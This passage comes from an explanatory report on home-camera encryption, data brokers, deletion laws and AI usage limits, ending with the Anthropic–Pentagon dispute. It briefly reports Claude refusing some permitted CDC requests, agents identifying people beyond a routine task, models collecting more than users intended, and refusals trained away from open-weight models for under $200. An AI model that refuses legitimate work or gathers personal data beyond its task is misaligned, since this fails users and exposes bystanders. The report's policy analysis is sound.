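| Tuesday 10:40, after 10 minutes | Ring's services can get the key and analyse the clip | Same | Ring has only the encrypted clip |
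| Wednesday 16:30, after 30 hours | Ring has deleted its key, but Denise can still watch | Same | Ring has only the encrypted clip |
| Next Tuesday, when Denise replays it | Her app lends Ring the key until processing ends | Same | Her phone decrypts the clip without sending Ring a key |

Newer TAKE cameras encrypt video with the five-minute key before sending it. Older ones can't, so Ring adds this encryption when the video reaches its servers and briefly handles the video without TAKE's protection. These older cameras also can't use end-to-end encryption. Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* lists four models that lacked it under Ring's earlier system, including the first Video Doorbell and the Video Doorbell Wired.

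Changing the setting affects only new recordings. If Denise switched to TAKE on 1 December and kept the 60-day storage period, Ring could still read some of her older clips until late January. If she turned off end-to-end encryption, Ring would still be unable to read the clips she had recorded with it.

In the earlier example, an AI agent checked eight previous Tuesdays for the same woman. TAKE would make such a search much harder after 24 hours for anyone relying on Ring's servers. Ring has readable video from all eight days under ordinary encryption, but with TAKE the agent would need keys from Denise's app, unless Ring had kept other records of what the videos showed.

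### Descriptions, search indexes and faces

Ring may well have such records. On the first day, its software can write a description of Joan's visit, index the clip for search and compare Joan's face with Denise's library. The white paper explains when Ring deletes the video keys, but it gives no deletion period for the descriptions, the search index or the face profiles.

Ring's support pages give a limit of 180 days for face profiles. If Denise had labelled Joan, Ring could keep the measurements of Joan's face for almost six months after losing the key to the video they came from.

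Video Search raises a similar question. According to Ring's privacy page, which ConductAtlas (2026) compared before and after the TAKE announcement, Video Search covers up to 180 days of recordings. Each time Denise searched, her app could send the keys for all those recordings, and Ring's servers could analyse the footage again. Or Ring could analyse each clip on the first day and keep an index of what it shows. Indexing would be much faster and cheaper, so it seems more likely, but Ring doesn't explain which method it uses.

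If Ring keeps a readable index, TAKE protects the Hallorans less than it appears to. An agent trying to learn why Joan visits doesn't need to see the video if it can read a dated entry such as "woman in a blue tunic rings the bell; an older woman lets her in." Ring could solve this by encrypting the index and the descriptions with the same short-lived keys, or by keeping them only on Denise's phone.

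Metadata remains readable in every mode. Ring stores the time of each recording beside the encrypted video and leaves technical details, such as the video format, unencrypted so its servers can handle the file. The list of recordings would therefore still show a visit at 10:30 every Tuesday, much as traffic analysis could.

### Where the enclave's protection ends

The enclave protects the keys, but Ring's software doesn't analyse the video there. The service that runs each feature receives a key, decrypts the clip in its own memory and then wipes the key. Ring says it checks and logs every release of a key, and that decrypted video doesn't leave the service. A faulty or altered service could still copy what it had decrypted. Ring is exploring a stricter design that would require these services to run inside enclaves too.

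TAKE also limits how long Ring can use the keys more than it limits what Ring can use them for. The services may have keys for any feature "active on the customer's account". That seems to include Search Party, which is on by default, though the white paper doesn't name it. If Ring later added a neighbourhood search for people and turned it on for everyone, the 24-hour limit would restrict the search to recent video but wouldn't prevent it.

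TAKE doesn't cover clips that Denise shares. When she makes a share link, Ring creates a separate copy in the cloud, which remains until she stops sharing it, according to Ring. Videos posted on Neighbors or given to Ring through its donation tool aren't covered either. Axon stores any clip she sends to the Columbus police through Community Requests, so destroying Ring's keys doesn't affect that copy.

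### What would police get?

Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* say the company can access a video only if neither TAKE nor end-to-end encryption protects it. A spokesperson confirmed that Ring would still hand over the encrypted files, according to Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police* and Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, but the guidelines don't mention this.

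Taken literally, the guidelines are wrong about the first 24 hours, when Ring's services can decrypt the video. Ring may mean that its staff can't use this access to answer a warrant, because the enclave is supposed to release keys only for the customer's features, which don't include giving video to police.

If a warrant arrived at 10:40 on Tuesday, ten minutes after Joan's visit, Ring could presumably change one of the services that decrypt Denise's video to save a readable copy, since it wrote those services. Ring doesn't discuss whether a court could order it to do so, or whether it would resist. By Wednesday afternoon, its copy of the key would be destroyed, and changing the servers couldn't bring it back. Ring would have to get the key from one of Denise's devices.

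The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that police, hackers and Ring employees could still get at video during the first 24 hours. The claim about employees contradicts Ring's privacy page, which states that only customers and the people they share videos with can view them. The white paper describes several barriers to staff access, so the warning is probably too broad if the system works as described. But the group is right that protection during the first day depends on Ring's software and rules in a way that later protection doesn't.

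Many police requests would arrive too late. Ring warns officers that it can take at least two business days to check their credentials before they can use its request system for the first time. Officers may also take days to learn that a camera filmed something. An order to preserve the video would help less than it does now, because the preserved copy would be encrypted and Ring doesn't mention preserving the keys.

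Police can still use an encrypted file if they find the key somewhere else. When Ring first introduced end-to-end encryption, the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that police could take a warrant to the camera's owner instead of to Amazon, Ring's parent company. The owner would then at least know about the warrant. Even if the owner had deleted a clip from their account, the keys on their phone might still open a copy that Ring had preserved.

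Police may have another way to get the key. On an Android phone, Ring's app can save a recovery key in the owner's Google Drive with the owner's permission. This recovery key opens an encrypted backup that Ring stores. Ring doesn't explain whether Google could read the recovery key. If Google could, police might get the recovery key from Google and the backup and video from Ring, and open the clip without going to Denise. This would apply to end-to-end encryption as well as TAKE, though she could avoid it by choosing another way to recover her videos.

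### Stolen passwords and lost phones

TAKE gives more protection against the hackers in the last section, most of whom had only an account password. Signing in is no longer enough to watch the video, because the phone or browser also needs the keys. TAKE would also help with a mistake like Wyze's, in which a server sent pictures to the wrong customers. If Ring sent Joan's clip to a stranger, the stranger's phone couldn't decrypt it.

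When Denise switches to TAKE, the app gives keys to every device with an active session on her account, including any that belongs to a stranger, who could be a former partner who never signed out. Ring does this so that customers don't have to add their phones one by one. Denise can look for unfamiliar devices in an activity log and scan a code on a device's screen to check that it is hers.

Under TAKE, newer cameras also store a recovery key by default. Someone setting up a new phone can sign in to the account, stand near the camera and collect the key over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The need to be near the camera keeps out a hacker in another country, but not someone in the household who knows the password and can pass the second login check. Denise can turn off this form of recovery, and end-to-end mode doesn't allow it.

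She can also recover her videos with a twelve-word passphrase, a cloud backup, a passkey or another phone that already has the keys. If she lost all of these, nobody, including Ring, could open her old recordings. She could create new keys, but she would have to set up every camera again.

### The price of end-to-end mode

In Ring's end-to-end mode, Ring's software can't search the video of Joan's visit, describe it or compare her face with a library. This is better for Joan than TAKE, but Denise decides whether to turn on end-to-end mode. If she does, she loses those features and the cloud alerts that distinguish a person from other movement. Consumer Reports also lists continuous recording as a lost feature, but the newer white paper says it still works.

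Losing shared access might bother a family more. If Greg watches the doorbell through his own account, he loses access as soon as Denise turns on end-to-end encryption for that camera. He could sign in on his phone with her password instead, but Consumer Reports considers separate accounts much safer than sharing a password.

Even in end-to-end mode, Denise has to trust Ring's software. The Mozilla Foundation reviewer asked whether the camera holds the key. According to the white paper, a newer camera must be able to work out the current video key to encrypt the video, but in that mode it doesn't store a recovery key. The reviewer also warned that the only defence against an unwanted camera update would be to take the camera offline. That risk remains because Ring writes the updates for both the camera and the app, and a malicious or compelled update could send out video or keys.

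### Reviews and the rollout

In *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of EFF grant that TAKE might add a "speed bump" but think it falls well short of the privacy people should expect from a security camera. Fight for the Future calls TAKE a big improvement and a victory for campaigners, but asks Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default. Despite their different reactions, both groups would prefer end-to-end encryption.

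In *Ring TAKE encryption*, Folgner (2026), a self-described long-standing sceptic of Ring, gives the company credit for destroying its keys, because a policy can be quickly rewritten but a destroyed key can't be recovered. He also notes that the white paper contains no independent audit. Anyone can inspect the Messaging Layer Security standard for weaknesses, but Ring designed the deletion process and the rules for releasing keys itself. An outside audit could check whether the running system matches the white paper, and whether readable descriptions or indexes remain after the keys are destroyed.

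EFF was more positive about Ring's first version of end-to-end encryption, writing in *Amazon Ring's End-to-End Encryption* (2021) that it might be "close to a best-practice implementation" if the software matched the published design. Ring has since disabled and replaced that version, according to its *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. EFF's 2021 assessment therefore doesn't cover the replacement.

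Amazon announced that TAKE would reach customers in phases from September 2026 and become the default worldwide once the rollout was complete, but gave no completion date. Customers keep their existing setting until Ring invites them to enrol, and some features and recovery methods won't work with TAKE until the rollout is finished. Many cameras, possibly including the Hallorans' doorbell, may therefore still use ordinary encryption.

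Amazon also published no figures on how many customers use end-to-end encryption (PPC Land, 2026). The number may be small, because owners have to find the setting and give up features they paid for. TAKE is clearly better than ordinary encryption, which is what owners who never open the settings would otherwise have.

### Apple's cameras and cloud AI

Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, which works with cameras from other makers, suggests that Ring's customers don't have to lose as many features to end-to-end encryption. The cameras store their video in iCloud with end-to-end encryption, so Apple can't read it. Owners still get alerts for people, animals, vehicles and packages, according to Consumer Reports. An Apple device in the home makes this possible by analysing the video before it is uploaded.

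The owner needs an iPhone and either an Apple TV or a HomePod speaker, so Apple's system wouldn't suit a family with Android phones. Recognising a package is also simpler than answering any question about two months of video. Apple's design shows that a company can provide basic alerts without seeing the pictures, but not that it could provide all of Ring's features that way.

Apple uses a system called Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that need more computing power than a phone or home device has. Apple says that its servers use the data only to answer the request and then delete it, and that its staff can't see it. Apple also publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and the user's device is designed not to send data to a server running any other software.

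Ring's enclave also has to prove which software it is running, but it sends the proof to Ring's own key system, not to Denise's phone. Ring then analyzes the video in ordinary services, while Apple protects the servers that do the analysis. Apple's users still depend on Apple to build the system correctly, and on researchers to notice if it doesn't, but they have a way to catch some broken promises. Ring hasn't described an equivalent way to check the services that analyze its customers' video.

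### Keeping the data at home

The most direct way to keep video from the company is not to upload it. Some cameras save their recordings on a memory card or a box inside the house. Police can still ask the owner for the video or get a warrant for the device, but they can't get it from the manufacturer. However, the owner then has to protect the only copy. Somebody removed Nancy Guthrie's doorbell, and any recording stored only inside it would have been lost. A storage box indoors would be safer, though a burglar could take that too.

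Storing data locally can change police work. Once Google moves Timeline's location histories onto users' phones, it has no central collection to search, so it can't supply the list of nearby devices that police started from in the *Chatrie* case.

Police can still get a warrant for a suspect's phone and read the Timeline on it, but they need a suspect first. A geofence warrant let them start with a place and find the suspects. Storing data on each user's device therefore mainly protects people police have no reason to suspect, such as the other 18 people whose positions Google handed over in that case. End-to-end encryption on doorbells would have a similar effect. Police could ask Denise for her clip, but they couldn't have Ring search the pictures from every camera in Columbus.

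The price for users is that they can lose their history along with the phone, unless they have turned on Google's encrypted backup.

The move also covers only one record of a person's movements. Google's other activity records, the phone company's logs and anything Greg's weather app has passed to a data broker are as readable as before.

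## Do limits on access and use hold?

Encryption can't protect a record from a holder who has to read it. Google's software reads Greg's mail to sort and search it, police read plate records to find stolen cars, and a data broker's customers need to read the files they buy. The people in these records depend on rules about who may look, for how long and for what purpose. Anyone with access can break these rules, so the protection they give depends largely on whether somebody would notice.

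### Search logs and stated reasons

An audit log records who searched for what, and when. Flock logs every licence plate search, along with the reason the officer entered. The log doesn't stop a bad search, but it can supply evidence afterwards. In the Lufkin case, an officer allegedly made more than 10,000 searches, thousands of them before anyone acted. Prosecutors could hardly have counted them without the log.

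Logs fail when nobody reads them or when the entries are meaningless, like the "la la la la" entered in Norfolk. Reading the reasons for Norfolk's 230,000 searches at one minute each would take a person about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Flock itself called traditional auditing "manual, tedious, and reactive" in a press release, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (Police Magazine, 2026). Flock's new tool shows an administrator searches that are unusual for the department.

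That should catch an officer who suddenly looks up one plate hundreds of times. It is less likely to catch one who checks on a former partner once a week, or a department where careless searching is normal, because the tool compares searches with the department's own habits. The release also doesn't mention any check on Flock's employees, and the complaint in Dunwoody was that they had viewed live video.

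AI agents could make auditing much cheaper by comparing every stated reason for a search with the department's case files. But an agent that runs searches can also fill in the reason box, and what it wrote would sound plausible even when it was false. Auditors would then have to check each reason against a record that the searcher doesn't control, such as a case that another officer opened.

### Caps on bulk access

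A company can limit how many records one account may fetch in an hour or a day. Ordinary users would rarely notice, since they have no reason to look up a million phone numbers.

In 2025, Gabriel Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna found that they could check more than 100 million phone numbers an hour for WhatsApp accounts. They confirmed 3.5 billion accounts, many with a public photo. They couldn't read any messages, but a list that connects phone numbers to faces would be very useful for record linkage. Meta then tightened its limit on these checks, which stopped the method from working on that scale.

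Caps do much less to protect someone who is the only target. A stranger interested in the Hallorans might need a dozen lookups, which no sensible cap would block. Caps also have to limit the right quantity. When the Texas deputy looked for the woman who had allegedly had an abortion, a single search could cover tens of thousands of cameras, so limiting the number of searches wouldn't have helped.

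### Shorter storage

New Hampshire has one of the strictest storage rules in the United States. Police there must delete a plate read within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for. They can't reconstruct a month of Joan's Tuesdays, whatever reason they enter for the search, because the data no longer exists. They also can't look back for a killer's car, as the Brown investigators did.

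A storage limit fails if copies survive it, as happened with Nancy Guthrie's doorbell video.

A storage limit can also fail when every copy is deleted on time. Under Flock's planned seven-day limit, a search for Joan's car would show only one Tuesday. But someone who ran the same search every week and wrote down the result would have four Tuesdays after a month. People seldom do this because it is tedious, but an agent could do it for thousands of cars. A short limit therefore protects people nobody was watching at the time much better than it protects people already under surveillance. To protect both, the limit would have to cover the notes as well as the original records.

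### Deletion orders

A regulator can make a company delete data it shouldn't have, as the FTC did with Ring. Ring can't easily ignore the FTC because it does business in the United States, and the FTC can go back to court if a company breaks an order.

Regulators struggle to enforce limits on companies over which they have little leverage, such as Clearview AI. The American company collected billions of photos from the web for a face-recognition service it sells to police. In 2022 France's data protection authority fined it €20 million and gave it two months to delete its data on people in France. The authority added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had sent no proof it had complied. Clearview has no office in the European Union and maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it.

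### Europe's rule on combining data

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, combine personal data. They include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Since March 2024, a gatekeeper has needed a user's consent to combine personal data from one of its designated core services with data from its other services. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose for a year.

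Google responded by letting European users choose which of its main services, such as Search, YouTube and Maps, may share data about them. Meta at first made Facebook and Instagram users choose between having their data combined and paying for an ad-free subscription. The European Commission decided that this wasn't a free choice and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta later agreed to offer a version that uses less personal data.

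For a connected home, the Act has a large gap. When the Commission chose the core services in 2023, it named no voice assistant, home camera or email service. On that list, the rule would apply as follows:

| Combination | Does the Act require consent? |
|---|---|
| Google Maps history and Nest video | Yes, because Maps is a core service |
| Amazon purchases and Alexa requests | Yes, because Amazon's marketplace is a core service |
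| Ring video and Alexa requests | No, because neither is a core service |
| Nest video and Gmail | No, because neither is a core service |

The last two rows are close to the combination that would reveal Irene's treatment. Europe's general data protection law still requires a legal basis for combining them. In Germany, Google has also promised the competition authority that it will offer users a similar choice for more than 25 other services, including Gmail and its voice assistant. But when a company must ask permission, it asks the account holder. If the Hallorans lived in Berlin, Greg could agree to link his services without Irene or Joan being asked.

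### One request to every data broker

Until this year, an American who wanted data brokers to delete their data had to find and contact each company. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, notes that reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep them out of Google's search results. People who can't find these pages can't easily use a right to deletion.

In January 2026, California opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which lets residents ask data brokers to delete their data through a single request. The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026) explains that a resident fills out a few forms and the state passes the request to every registered broker, more than 600 in all. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August and must check for new ones every 45 days, so a company that buys the same person's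 data again has to delete it again.

More than 300,000 people had signed up by mid-July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). With 600 brokers, that comes to about 180 million individual deletion requests, which people would not have written by hand. Still, those who signed up make up less than 1% of the state's population.

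The results since August are harder to judge. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), which the state regulator published in October, confirms that brokers are processing requests. But the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many records brokers have found and deleted, and the law doesn't require independent audits until 2028. Brokers also have to work out which of their records belong to the person asking, which is another use of record linkage. If a broker's matching misses some of those records, they stay in its files.

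DROP doesn't cover data that people gave a company directly, such as videos held by Ring or emails held by Google. It also excludes some public records, such as voter files, and it can't delete data held by an unregistered broker or copies that a government agency has already bought. Deleting part of the data can still help. The agent in the Swiss test needed both a location trace and a way to match an address to a name, so removing either one could have stopped it.

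In September California passed another law on the subject, which the regulator, CalPrivacy, announced in *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The Hallorans live in Ohio, so they can't use DROP.

### What the AI companies forbid

An AI developer usually doesn't hold the household's records, but it can restrict what customers do with its models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans collecting, monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation. Google forbids using its AI to track or monitor people without consent. Anthropic's public policy has a similar ban on tracking someone's location or communications. However, a model has no way to check consent, so if Denise asks when Joan usually comes, it can't determine whether Joan would mind.

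Companies back up these policies with technical measures. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes three safeguards for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and requires customers to agree to the policy.

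Monitoring has caught misuse at least once. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that searched social media for human-rights protests. OpenAI could do this because the conversations ran on its own servers. But ChatGPT had helped with the code before the ban, and the operators could have moved to another model afterward.

Refusals are less reliable. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, typed 55 plain requests into ChatGPT's public website and judged that 33 of the answers gave substantive guidance. ChatGPT helped with only four of the 11 requests about disinformation or censorship, but with 29 of the other 44.

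The study covers one chatbot between March and May 2026, with one attempt at each request and no record of which version answered. Hussain chose the requests to show the range of possible answers, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT would help an ordinary user. Some of the requests, such as planning a camera network, are normal work for a security company. ChatGPT only gave advice, and the study didn't test whether an agent with access to real records would carry out the surveillance.

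### Why refusal is hard

Someone who wants to know why Joan visits the Hallorans could avoid asking a model directly by having it describe a video, list the dates when a woman in a blue tunic appears, summarise some emails and find a clinic's staff page. People make requests like these every day for good reasons. The harm comes from combining the answers, which someone could do in a separate conversation or with another company's model, where the first developer can't see it. Lermen's method can be split up in the same way, into summarising, searching and comparing.

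A model could look at the whole conversation instead of each request, but it would still have to guess the user's motive. Suppose one in 10,000 camera owners who ask for a visitor's regular hours is a stalker, and a filter refuses 99% of the stalkers and 1% of everyone else. About 99 of every 100 people it refused would be innocent, including families checking when a carer arrived. These figures are invented, but any rare misuse of a common request creates the same problem.

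Sometimes there is no suspicious request to refuse. In Ko and colleagues' test, agents picked out a person while answering a routine business question.

Open-weight models make refusals weaker still. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't read the conversations, close the account or recall the model. Users can also train the refusals away. In 2023 Simon Lermen, who later led the study of Hacker News users, and two colleagues did this with Meta's largest Llama 2 model for under $200. Someone linking records may not need the best model, because a fairly cheap one did most of the comparing in Lermen's later system.

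But a model that runs independently of its developer can also run in the Hallorans' house without sending their requests to Amazon. A rule against open weights would remove that protection too.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can also put limits in its contract with a government. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

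According to the court's account of the undisputed facts, Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Software on the government version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If an analyst had violated the limits, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

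### The argument over purchased data

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, had said that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei, however, was worried about surveillance that is legal. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

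The talks reportedly broke down over this point. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, wanted permission to process commercial data that included locations and browsing histories. The Times also reported, as cited by The Spokesman-Review, that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its model on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans.

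Michael thought Anthropic was being hypocritical. "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale," he told Pirate Wires, and asked why he couldn't do the same. He has a point that AI companies collect a lot of personal data, and that the data is on sale to many other buyers. But a government, unlike an AI company, can use what it learns to investigate or arrest people.

Anthropic's second objection was about reliability. The company told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Ko and colleagues' results make this plausible.

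### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. It allowed all lawful uses, with some limits on monitoring Americans. Critics pointed out that it didn't clearly rule out analysis of purchased data. Two days later the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance that expressly covers "commercially acquired" personal information, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA couldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

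On paper, OpenAI therefore obtained much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. The difference may lie in the wording of the new terms, which ban "intentional" use for domestic surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Tech Policy Press and EFF both warn that this could leave room for incidental collection. For example, an analyst might search a purchased location file for people who had met a foreign suspect. If Greg had been in the same café, the search would process his movements too, and the Pentagon could argue that it hadn't tracked him deliberately.

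Fortune (2026) raised the further problem that the contract relies on existing laws and on Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's separate bans would have stayed the same if the law became looser, unless Anthropic chose to change them.

Competition also weakens any one company's refusal. Anthropic could withhold its own model from this work but couldn't prevent the work from being done. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" by late February, and that Michael claimed OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

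### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to label it a risk. So far, it has won in one and lost in the other.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also noted that officials kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

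On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that it was reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

The two judges' views of the technical risk are closer than they seem. Anthropic can't switch off an installed model, but a model can refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it uses a model, though testing may not find them all.

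On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed decisions that favoured the government.

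Neither ruling decides whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't settle that, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

### Should the law or the vendor set the limit?

The government holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Michael claimed that the company expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military can't base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

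This argument is serious and doesn't depend on trusting the Pentagon. Voters can't remove Amodei or Altman. A company can also loosen or tighten its policy whenever it likes, and another company might use the same power to block something the public wants. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the department already had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

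Congress has set few limits on the purchased data in dispute, which weakens the government's case. "All lawful uses" therefore covers much that legislators have never voted to allow. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Rules written by Congress would apply to every vendor, including those that had already agreed to all lawful uses.
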